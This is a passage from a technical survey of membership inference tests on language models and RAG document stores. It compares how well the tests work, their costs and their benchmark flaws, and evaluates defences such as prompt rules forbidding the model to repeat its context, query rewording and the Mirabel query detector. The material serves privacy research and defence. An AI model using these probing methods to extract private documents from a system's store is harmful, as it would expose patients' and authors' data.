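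They then replaced only the non-members, using Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards. The members dated from before March 2020. On the largest model, the AUC of a test that compares its loss with a second model's rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model had not changed, so the improvement came from comparing old articles with newer ones. About a third of the seven-word runs in the original non-members also occurred in the training data, compared with 14% for the newer articles.

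Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to identify members with "blind" classifiers, which work from the texts alone, without using a model. On eight published benchmarks, these classifiers beat the best reported membership tests. The table gives six of the comparisons.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best membership test | Blind classifier |
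|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA, extracts from books | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI, images with captions | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

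Some of the classifiers were simple. On WikiMIA, one that checked whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 found 52.3% of the members at an FPR of 5%. For the arXiv papers in the third row, the classifier labelled a paper as a member if it cited only work from before 2022, and it made no false positives. The one-month comparison shows that the problem is hard to remove completely, although the gap between 2.5% and 2.7% is too small to show that the blind classifier was better.

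Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, looked for the words that distinguished members from non-members. On WikiMIA, these were mostly years. The Project Gutenberg benchmark matched members and non-members by original publication date, yet a word-counting classifier still had an AUC of 0.997, because the website had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUC only to 0.889. The books the website released later also contained fewer archaic spellings and offensive terms.

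Removing non-members that share text with the training data can create a new difference between members and non-members if the filter is too strict. Duan and colleagues discarded non-members if more than 20% of their seven-word runs occurred in the training data. On biomedical papers from PubMed Central, this raised the AUC of the plain loss from 0.51 to 0.78 because the remaining non-members were unusual papers. Meeus and colleagues' classifier, which never queried a model, also reached 0.78 on a benchmark with this filter. Duan and colleagues had warned against using the filter to build benchmarks.

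### What later experiments changed

Some newer benchmarks still divide texts by date. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* acknowledges that WikiMIA-24, one of its benchmarks, probably has the same flaw as WikiMIA, because it only moves the dividing date.

The 2024 papers left it unclear whether training on a text leaves too little trace to detect or whether the tests miss it. The randomised experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* suggests that both are partly true. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology repeated one stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published training data. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and added one randomly chosen document from each pair to the training data. The developer's original run, which did not include these documents,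 showed how the model would have behaved without them.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the added document only once and had not seen either document before. Compared with the original model, the new model favoured the added document over its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure has a measurable effect. But tests that used only the new model's token probabilities, without the original for comparison, had AUCs of about 0.52 to 0.57.

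In the experiment, the added training texts, mostly arXiv papers, also raised the average log-likelihood of arXiv papers the model had never seen by 0.042 nats per token. Training on a particular paper raised its average log-likelihood by only another 0.023 nats per token. Learning the subject and style of arXiv papers therefore had a larger effect than seeing the paper itself.

Using unrelated non-members for comparison can therefore produce false positives. The researchers compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that the model had not seen. In more than 99.9% of trials, the comparison wrongly identified the papers as training data. Testing more papers would not fix this, because the difference between papers and forum posts affects all of them.

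### Near-copies in the training data

Matching by subject does not solve the problem of near-copies. A news agency's story may appear on dozens of websites with small edits, and a model may have trained on several of those versions but not on the one in dispute. Rezaei and Liu argued in 2022 that membership tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but not reliably which of those items it trained on.

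Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how often near-copies in the training data cause false positives for news articles. They fine-tuned many versions of Pythia 2.8B, varying whether the training data included each target article and whether it included near-copies. They set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using models trained on neither. When the training data contained near-copies but not the article itself, the test labelled the article as a member 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-copies, the error rate was 1–2%.

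Deduplication did not prevent false positives. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of two articles as the number of five-token runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. They removed near-copies with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the model. The remaining near-copies, with similarities between 0.5 and 0.8, still produced false positive rates of 92% to 99% at a threshold meant to give 5%.

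Shared wording caused most of these errors. When paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the originals replaced the near-copies, the FPR was 10% at the same 5% setting. Paraphrases had a stronger effect in another experiment, in which a model trained on the data several times. The AUC for detecting that the model had trained on paraphrases of a text was 0.89.

Training on the exact article left some extra evidence. When near-copies were present in every case, the AUC for detecting the article itself was 0.75. But a threshold strict enough to avoid false positives from near-copies found only 17% of the articles that were in the training data with near-copies, and none of those that were there without them. If near-copies might exist, Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting only that the model has seen the article or something very similar.

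Their figures come from fine-tuned models and tests that use token probabilities, so they cannot be used as error rates for a commercial chatbot. Near-copies should be at least as serious a problem in a document store, because the assistant can quote them directly.

### Does a paraphrase count as a member?

Under the usual definition, only the exact text is a member. Duan and colleagues question whether this definition is always useful. Someone trying to learn a company's plans would find "Q2 2025 release" as revealing as the original "Product launch in Q2, 2025".

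Whether a text with the same content should count as a match depends on the purpose of the test. For a patient, a paraphrased record that reveals the same diagnosis is just as harmful as the original. A publisher claiming that a company copied an article needs stronger evidence, since the system may have learned the facts from an independent report. An auditor checking whether an operator has deleted a document may need to find every version of it.

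The tests also differ in what they detect. Yes/no questions check whether a system has the facts, so a system that has only a good paraphrase of the text should pass. It should score lower on masked words, which also check the wording. A tester who wants to know whether the system has the exact text should therefore include details of wording that a paraphrase would probably change.

Tests that use token probabilities can be very sensitive to wording. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in known members with similar ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary non-members, the test that uses a second model flagged only 1.9% of the altered arXiv texts and 3.0% of the altered Wikipedia texts. This seems to contradict the results on near-copies, possibly because the substitutions made the texts less natural. The Pythia models had also seen the originals only about once, so there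 was little trace to detect.

Even a change of file format can weaken the evidence. In the OLMo experiment, some papers entered the training data as text from their LaTeX source files. When the researchers tested the model on text from the PDFs of the same papers, the effect of training was about a third as large, although the estimate is imprecise.

Another proposal defines membership by a neighbourhood of similar texts. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that planted text outside the neighbourhood can still trigger a false positive, which an author with a grudge could use to bring a baseless lawsuit.

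### Can a membership test prove training?

The right comparison for an accuser is the same model retrained without the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot produce this for a commercial system. Researchers instead compare the disputed text with other texts, but Zhang and colleagues reject the usual ways of choosing them.

Texts published after the model's training cutoff are easy to find, but they differ in date and topic from those published before it. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference but does not test older texts. It may also miss real copying. If a developer collected a newspaper's archive a year before the cutoff, none of the articles from the final month before the cutoff would be members, even though older articles could be.

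Unpublished drafts avoid the date problem, but the published version may be better written, and other people may have quoted it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the published name a higher probability, because that name appears in reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. A fair comparison would have to replace the name in all of those texts too and retrain the model.

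Some researchers have responded by trying to control the share of false identifications in a whole set of flagged texts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to guarantee this, and *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* has a similar aim. This guarantee suits an auditor screening a large archive, but an author cannot use it to learn whether the verdict on one particular book is wrong.

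A test with such a guarantee may also identify very few members. The OLMo researchers screened their documents with a 5% limit on false discoveries. Comparing the two models' likelihoods identified none of the 4,832 members, even when half of the candidates were members. A score that also allowed for the noise in each document identified about 54.

In the same experiment, the KTH researchers could build the right comparison because OLMo's developer had released its data, training order and intermediate models. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, needing 14 matched pairs instead of 13 to detect training on a collection. Most commercial developers do not publish what such a comparison requires.

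Even with a good comparison model, the likelihood comparison may not classify individual texts reliably. It found only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1% when all documents shared a single threshold. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, it found 52% of members among StackExchange posts but only 5.5% among full arXiv papers.

Near-copies of the disputed text strengthen the objection. Zhang and colleagues' comparison removes only the disputed text, so any near-copies remain in the training data. A tester who does not know about the near-copies may train a comparison model without them, and then mistake their effect for evidence that the disputed text was in the original model's training data.

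### Controls that separate the two

The most direct control for a document store is to ask the same questions with retrieval turned off. An outside tester usually cannot do this, but may be able to query the same language model separately if its identity is known, and then drop any question the model answers correctly on its own. This controls for knowledge in the weights, easy guesses and clues in the query, but not for related documents in the store. Accuracy without retrieval can also overstate p0. It would have done so for Llama, which scored higher on questions about absent papers when given no documents than when given unrelated ones.

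Matched non-members can also account for related documents, but only if the store is as likely to hold documents related to the reference texts as documents related to the target. For the velartine report, suitable reference texts would be reports of other migraine trials with similar publicity, length and format. A classifier given only the texts can reveal a poor match, but Meeus and colleagues warn that a simple classifier may miss subtle differences.

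Researchers can remove near-copies from a test collection, but filtering too strictly leaves only unusual texts. An outsider, who cannot change the hospital's store, can instead search for published versions of the report and ask about details missing from them. If the press release mentions the coffee but not the number of patients, it is better to ask about the number.

A randomly held-out version gives the tester a known p0. Before publishing a report, a journal could write two equally natural versions of each of ten minor details, publish one of each at random and keep the others private. It could later ask the system to choose between the versions. A system that had seen no copy of the report would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking all ten published versions. The details must be too dull for anyone to repeat elsewhere, because otherwise the system could learn them without seeing the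 report, as in the Harry Potter case.

A random string planted in a document is very hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a random number to news articles to test whether a model was trained on them. Their test requires token probabilities, but testing a document store can be simpler, because an assistant that retrieves the report can quote the string. If the report carried a random nine-digit reference number, a single guess would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. A correct answer would therefore show that the system had access to that report or to a copy that kept the number. A wrong answer would be only weak evidence that the report was absent, since the operator's software might have removed the number or the search might have missed it.

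Authors can also watermark their text by giving it a hidden statistical preference for certain words. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a watermark can be detectable in a model even if only 5% of its training text carries it.

For texts already in circulation, a recommended test is to try to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt that does not contain it. The test needs only text access, and a model is very unlikely to produce 50 unusual tokens in the right order by chance. A successful reproduction shows that the model was exposed to the passage, but the source could be a quotation or an unauthorised copy.

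## What each signal requires and how they compare in the same tests

A publisher with only one article and a chat window cannot run every membership test on a document store. Some tests need token probabilities or documents known to be in the store, and others need dozens of queries per text. The table lists each test's requirements.

| Test | Output the tester sees | Reference set | Other models | Special control | Queries per document | Suitable texts |
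|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-MIA | Yes or no | None | None | None | 1 | Short enough to paste in full |
| S²MIA | Text, plus token probabilities in the original version | Members and non-members | Embedding model in some versions | None | 1 | Two related halves, such as a question and its answer |
| MBA | Words for the blanks | Members and non-members | Proxy model and spelling model | None | 1 | At least five words that are hard to guess |
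| DCMI, yes/no version | Yes or no | None | Model that alters the text | None | 2 | A few words whose reversal changes the meaning |
| DCMI with probabilities | Probability of "Yes" | Non-members, and members at the strongest level | Model that alters the text | None | 2 | As above |
| MEntA | Full sentences | Members and non-members | Question writer and NLI model | None | 5 | Specific details throughout |
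| Interrogation Attack | Yes, no or "I don't know" | Non-members | Question writer and shadow model | None | 30 | More than two or three lines, and not generic |
| E-MIA | Short answers | Members and non-members | Exam writer | None | 28 | At least 50 tokens, with facts that have one right answer |
| BudgetLeak | Text | A copy of the system, or a batch of candidates | Embedding model | Limit on answer length | 14 | A question with a known answer |

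Known members are the hardest of these requirements for an outsider to obtain. The Interrogation Attack needs only non-members, so in this respect it is easier to run than MBA or MEntA, despite its 30 queries. A tester could instead reuse a published threshold, such as E-MIA's 62.2 points out of 100, but would not know the threshold's false positive rate (FPR) on a new kind of text.

Published lists of requirements disagree, partly because some tests exist in several versions. Nguyen and colleagues list S²MIA as a black-box test that needs no shadow model or dataset, but they are describing a text-only version. The *DCMI* paper describes the original version, which it says needs token probabilities and some of the store's own documents. Nguyen and colleagues also say that MEntA needs no shadow model, since no model has to produce expected answers. MEntA still needs one model to write the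 questions and another to grade the replies.

### Queries and money

Screening 1,000 documents would take 1,000 queries with MBA, 5,000 with MEntA, 28,000 with E-MIA and 30,000 with the Interrogation Attack. Preparation costs little with any of them. Naseh and colleagues calculated a cost of $0.017 per document for the Interrogation Attack, or $17 per 1,000. Guan and colleagues paid $0.0063 for each exam, or $6.30 per 1,000. The number of queries is therefore likely to limit testers more than the money.

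Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the Interrogation Attack costs between 15 and 65 times as much per document as MEntA. A factor of six comes from asking 30 questions instead of five. The rest comes mainly from the shadow model, GPT-4o-mini, which has to answer every question as well. The ratio is highest when the system under test uses Gemma 2 2B, because that model is so cheap that the shadow model accounts for nearly all of the cost. (Gemma's price is itself an estimate, half the price of a larger model.)

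This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the questions, which Naseh and colleagues put at about $0.013 per document, including the short description of the subject. Nguyen and colleagues put the rest of the Interrogation Attack at about $0.003. The choice of model to write the questions therefore affects the total more than any cost Nguyen and colleagues counted, and a tester could use the same cheap model for both tests.

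### Does a stronger signal need more?

If Guan and colleagues are right that testers trade robustness against feasibility, the more demanding tests should separate members from non-members better.

A comparison of two tests is fairest when the researchers running it developed neither, because researchers have an interest in their own test doing well. Naseh and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues all compared their own methods with S²MIA and MBA. Each team used four models and the same three collections (NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID), for 36 settings in all. MBA, the more demanding of the two, had the higher AUC in 25 of them. Eight of the 11 exceptions involved Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, which may not reliably return numbered answers in the required format.

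That result fits the claim, but others do not. Liu and colleagues also ran Min-K%, which needs token probabilities, and its AUC was only 0.38 to 0.65. The yes/no version of DCMI needs just two queries and no reference set, yet it had a higher AUC than MBA in 10 of 12 settings in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. However, a tester cannot adjust its false-positive rate.

MBA is also an exception when the system doesn't reword the query. Naseh and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 and found that MBA's single masked copy of the document gave an AUC of 0.988 to 0.998, compared with 0.944 to 0.979 for their own 30 questions. At 1% FPR, MBA found 75% to 99% of the members, while the 30 questions found 33% to 78%. MBA lost its AUC lead when the system reworded queries before searching.

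MEntA gets a strong signal from five queries, which challenges the claim. In its designers' comparison, it had the highest AUC in 11 of 12 settings, although its lead was below 0.01 in three of those 11. It also found the most members at a 1% false-positive rate in all 12 settings.

That comparison limited the Interrogation Attack to five questions, a sixth of its usual number. Its original results used the same four models and three collections, and both papers retrieved three documents, so their figures can be compared. With 30 questions, the Interrogation Attack had a higher AUC than MEntA in all 12 settings. At 1% FPR, however, MEntA found more members in five of the 12, including all four on TREC-COVID. The retrievers differed, and only Naseh and colleagues had the system reword the queries, so small differences mean little. Still, five open questions seem to provide much of the evidence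 that 30 yes/no questions do.

E-MIA's results are also evidence against the claim, because it achieved near-perfect AUCs with text-only access and no special control. It requires the 28 questions and documents whose membership is known.

Asking more questions usually improves the result within a single test, but the number of questions is a poor guide to choosing between tests.

### The same test in other hands

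The next table compares the AUC reported in each test's original paper with the AUC that other teams measured. The ranges cover different models and collections.

| Test | Original paper | Liu and colleagues | Naseh and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-MIA | 0.74–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.81 | – | – |
| S²MIA | 0.77–0.89 | 0.46–0.69 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.49–0.73 | 0.77–0.86 |
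| MBA | 0.86–0.90 | (original) | 0.71–0.91 | 0.52–0.89 | 0.68–0.86 |
| Interrogation Attack | 0.93–0.995 | – | (original) | 0.63–0.93, with five questions | 0.91–0.95 |
| DCMI, yes/no version | About 0.6–0.8 | – | – | 0.55–0.94 | – |

Naseh and colleagues report RAG-MIA's accuracy, which equals its AUC when a test gives only a yes or no and the two groups are the same size. Correcting the probable error in its calculation would make the original RAG-MIA range about 0.66 to 0.88.

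Most tests did worse when other researchers ran them, but DCMI often did better. On TREC-COVID, its designers measured 66% accuracy for the yes/no version on a standard system. Nguyen and colleagues measured an AUC between 0.77 and 0.89 on the same collection with three of their four models. Those three are newer than any model tested in *DCMI* and may be better at detecting that an altered text contradicts a stored one.

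The choice of model explains much of the variation in RAG-MIA's results. Naseh and colleagues measured 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama 3.1, but 0.52 to 0.55 with the other models. Llama 3 also gave the best result in the original paper. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which answered "Yes" to almost everything. Their system also retrieved ten documents instead of four, which gave the model more text to compare.

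Most of the later experiments ran S²MIA without token probabilities, but this explains only a small part of its decline in performance. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, restoring perplexity raised the AUC by at most 0.11. The *DCMI* paper also provided the probabilities and tested S²MIA on HealthCareMagic, where the original paper had reported an AUC of 0.80 to 0.82. Its accuracy was between 51% and 54% across five RAG systems, and neither a different collection nor missing probabilities can explain that gap.

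### One model, three collections, different results

Three of the papers tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same three collections with three retrieved documents, so their results allow a closer comparison. The table gives the range of AUCs across the collections.

| Test | Naseh and colleagues, queries reworded | Naseh and colleagues, queries unchanged | Nguyen and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
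| S²MIA | 0.70–0.75 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.80–0.83 |
| MBA | 0.85–0.91 | 0.988–0.998 | 0.69–0.83 | 0.83–0.84 |
| Interrogation Attack | 0.93–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.81–0.93, with five questions | 0.93–0.95 |

Rewording the queries made MBA perform much worse. The search still fetched at least 98% of the members, so the drop occurred after retrieval. A reworded query may no longer have its blanks in sentences that match the stored document. But Nguyen and colleagues also left the queries unchanged in this comparison, and their AUCs for MBA were still 0.16 to 0.29 lower than those of Naseh and colleagues on the same collections.

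The instructions to the system are one possible cause. Nguyen and colleagues asked it for one or two sentences with a brief explanation, which suits MEntA's open questions better than a list of blanks. One added instruction, to summarise retrieved text instead of repeating it, raised S²MIA's AUC from 0.711 to 0.850 with Phi-4 on NFCorpus, although the team was testing it as a defence.

Naseh and colleagues used a small Qwen model as the proxy that chooses MBA's blanks, while Nguyen and colleagues used the model that answered the queries. An outsider would not normally know which model that was. Neither paper isolates the effect of the choice of proxy.

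The accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues report for MBA are also too low to be accuracies at the best threshold, as the paper describes them. With Command R on NFCorpus, MBA found 44% of the members at 5% FPR. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that threshold gives an accuracy of 69.5%, but the paper reports 61.6%. A fixed threshold may have produced the lower figure, so the AUC is a better basis for comparison.

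The same table shows why E-MIA's results cannot be ranked directly against MEntA's. With Llama 3.1, E-MIA had an AUC of at least 0.996 on all three collections, while MEntA's was between 0.80 and 0.94, but neither group ran the other's test. S²MIA's AUC was also about 0.29 higher in the experiments by Guan and colleagues than in those by Nguyen and colleagues, so something about Guan and colleagues' set-up made members easier to identify, at least for S²MIA.

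Evidence conflicts on whether the tests do worse when the system retrieves more documents. Naseh and colleagues found that S²MIA, MBA and their own test generally did. Liu and colleagues found that AUC stayed roughly constant for MBA between five and 20 documents, and for MEntA between three and 20.

### What five questions do to the Interrogation Attack

The shorter question list seems to explain most of the Interrogation Attack's decline with Llama. Naseh and colleagues also tested the attack with five questions on that model, and it still outperformed rival attacks on every collection, which requires an AUC above 0.85. Nguyen and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93.

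Asking a sixth as many questions does not by itself explain the results with Gemma 2. If the answers are independent, this cut divides the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, by √6. Assuming roughly normal scores, the AUC on NFCorpus would fall from the original 0.984 to about 0.81, or by less if the answers are correlated. Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.627, so something else in their set-up probably lowered the result.

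Detection suffers most at strict thresholds. So many non-members tied for the top score that the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) was zero in 11 of the 12 settings. With Llama on TREC-COVID, it was zero even at 5% FPR. If the five answers were independent and equally difficult, the hit rate for non-members, p0, would have to be above 0.55 for more than 5% of non-members to have all five answers correct.

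MEntA's TPR at 1% FPR stayed above 30% with five questions, probably because open questions are harder to answer by chance.

### A test set that was probably not balanced

Liu and colleagues say that they tested on 500 members and 500 non-members, but their results for RAG-MIA on HealthCareMagic are inconsistent with that split. With equal groups, their reported precision of 0.80 and TPR of 0.91 would imply an FPR of about 23% and an accuracy of 0.84, but they report an accuracy of 0.75.

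The three figures are enough to estimate the share of members, π:

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − TPR × (2 − 1/precision))

This gives 0.25/0.3175, or about 79%. With a share of 80% and an FPR of 91%, the precision would be 0.80 and the accuracy 0.746, which match the published figures after rounding. The AUC of 0.49 supports this, because it implies the FPR was at least as high as the TPR. GPT-4o-mini must have answered "Yes" to about nine in ten texts, whether or not the store held them.

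The same formula gives a share between 78% and 84% for 11 of the 15 rows in the results table. Liu and colleagues put 80% of each collection into the store and left out the rest, so they may have calculated these figures on a random sample of the collection instead of the balanced set.

The error also affects how MBA's own results look. On the Bing questions, MBA had a precision of 0.91 and a TPR of 0.85. These figures would imply an FPR of 8% if members and non-members were equal in number, but with 80% members it is about 34%. On Natural Questions, the FPR rises from 10% to about 40%. These estimates are sensitive to rounding, but both 34% and 40% would be far too high to support an accusation.

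Liu and colleagues chose MBA's threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR. When 80% of the texts are members, a test that labels every text a member has an F1 score of 0.89, and MBA scored 0.88 to 0.90. MBA's F1 scores are therefore almost uninformative. Measured by AUC, which does not depend on the share of members, MBA separated the groups far better than RAG-MIA did.

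### Small models and public documents

Most of these results come from small models. Naseh and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Guan and colleagues all tested systems built on models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The E-MIA experiments used GPT-5-mini, but only to write exams. Liu and colleagues used commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5) to answer the queries, but in a RAG system they built themselves.

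A larger model could improve or worsen the results. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, every test except S²MIA did worst with Gemma 2 2B, so a more capable model may raise the hit rate for members. It may also raise p0, especially on public collections like these. A hospital's internal reports should be less familiar to the model, but they may follow a template and share most of their wording, which would make them harder to tell apart.

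Nguyen and colleagues state that they tested no commercial RAG service or company system, to avoid a real privacy breach. The *DCMI* researchers came closer by testing Dify and MaxKB, but they ran their own isolated copies of both platforms.

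## What defences do to each signal

An operator who wants to keep a document store's contents secret can change the search, the model's instructions or the answer. That choice determines which signals weaken.

### Rules that tell the model to refuse

The easiest defence to add is a rule in the prompt template. Anderson and colleagues added two rules, which made it "illegal" to repeat the context or to ask whether a specific text, fact or passage appeared in it. The model had to answer "unanswerable" to any such request. The search still fetches the velartine report and adds it to the model's context, so the rules change only the model's answer.

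The table gives RAG-MIA's TPR, then its FPR.

| Model and texts | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, HealthCareMagic | 95% / 20% | 9% / 0% |
| Llama, Enron | 78% / 30% | 42% / 4% |
| Mistral, HealthCareMagic | 42% / 10% | 11% / 1% |
| Mistral, Enron | 61% / 17% | 52% / 6% |
| Flan, HealthCareMagic | 100% / 61% | 67% / 2% |
| Flan, Enron | 100% / 56% | 77% / 4% |

The rules nearly stopped the test on Llama with medical texts, where about 96% of replies no longer contained a yes or a no. They had much less effect with the other models and with the emails.

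False positives fell proportionally more than true positives, so a "yes" became stronger evidence of membership. On the medical texts, a "yes" from Flan multiplied the odds of membership by 1.6 without the rules and by about 33 with them. Flan answered "no" more often with the rules, especially about texts that were not in the store, but never replied "unanswerable". The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates grew from 39 percentage points to 65. In all six rows, the rules would help an intruder who cares only about reliable positives.

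Anderson and colleagues also tried moving the retrieved text into Llama's system prompt, next to the rules. RAG-MIA's TPR and FPR then fell to 1% or less on both collections, so the black-box test detected almost no members. But the token probabilities still revealed membership. On the Enron emails, the gray-box AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 without any defence.

The rules need no extra software or computing time, but they could block legitimate questions from ordinary users. They forbid asking whether a fact appears in the context, which is what a doctor does when asking whether the velartine report mentions dizziness. Anderson and colleagues measured the rules' effect on their test but didn't measure it on questions like this one. The rules also don't cover plain questions such as "How many patients took velartine?", so they do little against content probing.

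### Rewording the question or the answer

An operator can have a second model reword each question before the search, or each answer before the user sees it. Guan and colleagues tried both. The table shows how often each test was correct.

| Test | No rewording | Question reworded | Answer reworded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 74.1% | 72.2% | 48.4% | 46.2% |
| MBA | 60.7% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
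| Interrogation Attack | 98.2% | 80.1% | 96.3% | 69.1% |
| E-MIA | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

Rewording the answer lowered S²MIA's performance by 25.7 percentage points, to about chance level, because S²MIA scores shared wording. The Interrogation Attack's performance fell by only 1.9 points, since rewording a yes doesn't change its meaning. Rewording the question lowered the Interrogation Attack's performance by 18.1 points, probably because the search missed more of the members. Retrieval recall fell from 98.6% to 87.1%.

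With both kinds of rewording, recall was lower still, at 82.5%. But rewording an answer cannot affect a search that has already finished, so differences of a few points may just be variation between runs. The table also provides little evidence about MBA, which was not far above guessing to begin with.

Li and colleagues' earlier evidence on S²MIA is contradictory. They tested it against three defences: rewording the questions, instructing the model to summarise retrieved text instead of repeating it, and reordering the retrieved documents. They write in the abstract that S²MIA can escape all three, but in the results section that the first two "effectively mitigate" it. The figures support the results section. The AUC was 0.77 to 0.89 without a defence, 0.51 to 0.61 with reworded questions, and 0.49 to 0.60 with the instruction to summarise. Even reordering, which they describe as having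 only a marginal effect, lowered it to 0.59 to 0.70.

Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for the first two. They ran five tests on a system using Phi-4, and the table gives the AUC averaged over NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID. The Interrogation Attack used five questions per document instead of 30. The last column relates to differential privacy, discussed below.

| Test | No defence | Summarise, don't repeat | Question reworded | Documents shuffled | Noise in the output |
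|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| MBA | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| DCMI, yes/no version | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Interrogation Attack | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| MEntA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Two of the defences made S²MIA considerably more accurate. One possible reason is that BLEU penalises short outputs, so members' scores would rise if a reworded query or an instruction to summarise led the system to write more about a retrieved document. An operator cannot assume that a defence that worked in one system will help in another.

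Shuffling the documents barely matters to most of the tests because the target is still in the prompt.

Rewording adds a model call to every question and can distort what the user meant. Nguyen and colleagues limited that risk by telling the rewording model to keep technical terms, names and numbers unchanged. A hospital would need the same rule for answers, since "40 mg" must not become "a moderate dose". But content probing relies on those same details. Rewording can therefore safely remove the author's phrasing, but removing the facts would make the assistant worse.

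### Screening queries

Some operators use a detector to block suspicious queries before the search. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector built on GPT-4o caught nearly all queries that contained half a document or a masked copy of one, but very few that looked like ordinary questions. Such detectors also flag some legitimate queries. Nguyen and colleagues found that theirs flagged 3% of ordinary questions on NFCorpus, 8% on TREC-COVID and 15% on SCIDOCS.

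Choi and colleagues propose a different detector, Mirabel, which uses the similarity scores from the search rather than the query's wording. A query that contains much of the velartine report will be far closer to the stored report than to any other document, whereas an ordinary question about migraine should be moderately close to several.

Mirabel takes the highest similarity between the query and any stored document, and asks whether it is too high to be the largest of many random values. Let *n* be the number of documents, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the similarities without the highest one. If those similarities follow a normal distribution, their maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives the threshold

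τ = μ + σ√(2 ln *n*) + *c*σ/√(2 ln *n*)

At the 5% significance level that Choi and colleagues use, *c* is 2.97. In a store of 10,000 documents with a mean similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold would be about 0.70. Mirabel would flag a query with a best match of 0.90 but not one with a best match of 0.60.

When Mirabel flags a query, it removes the closest document from the results, and the assistant answers from the others. This is better than refusing, because Mirabel flags a query only when the store holds something very close to it, so a refusal would suggest that the target is there. With the document hidden, the answer should look like one from a store that never had it.

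In a system using Llama 3.2 3B, Mirabel lowered the average accuracy of the Interrogation Attack from 84% to 53%, of MBA from 87% to 57% and of S²MIA from 64% to 52%. On SCIDOCS, MBA still found 28% of the members at a false-positive rate of about 7%, so a positive result multiplied the odds of membership by nearly four.

### The dispute over Mirabel's false alarms

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel at the same significance level and found that it flagged 60% of ordinary questions on NFCorpus, 88% on SCIDOCS and 52% on TREC-COVID. On TREC-COVID, it flagged only 45% of MEntA's queries, so ordinary users set it off more often than the test did. (Mirabel is meant to catch only queries about members, so the 45% may partly reflect queries about non-members.)

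They attribute the lower false alarm rates that Choi and colleagues originally reported to the choice of data, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which are sets of general-knowledge questions not tied to particular documents. This can't be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues also measured detection on three other datasets. Their precision and recall for MBA's queries imply false alarm rates of about 25% on NFCorpus, 26% on SCIDOCS and zero on TREC-COVID, although the zero rests on only 50 questions.

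The two teams used different embedding models, which changes every similarity score. They probably also used different ordinary questions, since Nguyen and colleagues sampled 1,000 for TREC-COVID.

Even the lower figures are five times the 5% that the formula should give. The formula treats similarities as random draws, but a good question often has one document that answers it, and a good search engine gives that document a high score.

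Mirabel is designed to hide one document and still answer, so a false alarm does less harm than Nguyen and colleagues suggest when they describe nearly 90% of legitimate users being blocked or asked for extra verification. With five retrieved documents, the share of responses containing the correct answer fell only from 27.2% to 25.3% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on TriviaQA. The answers in those tests came from Wikipedia, where another passage often contains the same fact. If the velartine report is the only document about velartine, hiding it removes the answer, and a clinician who asks a precise question about the trial is the user most likely to lose it.

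### What differential privacy guarantees

The defences so far come with measurements but no guarantee against a better test. Differential privacy offers one by limiting how much any single document can affect the output. Let *D* and *D*′ be two stores that differ by one document. A system *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of outputs *A*,

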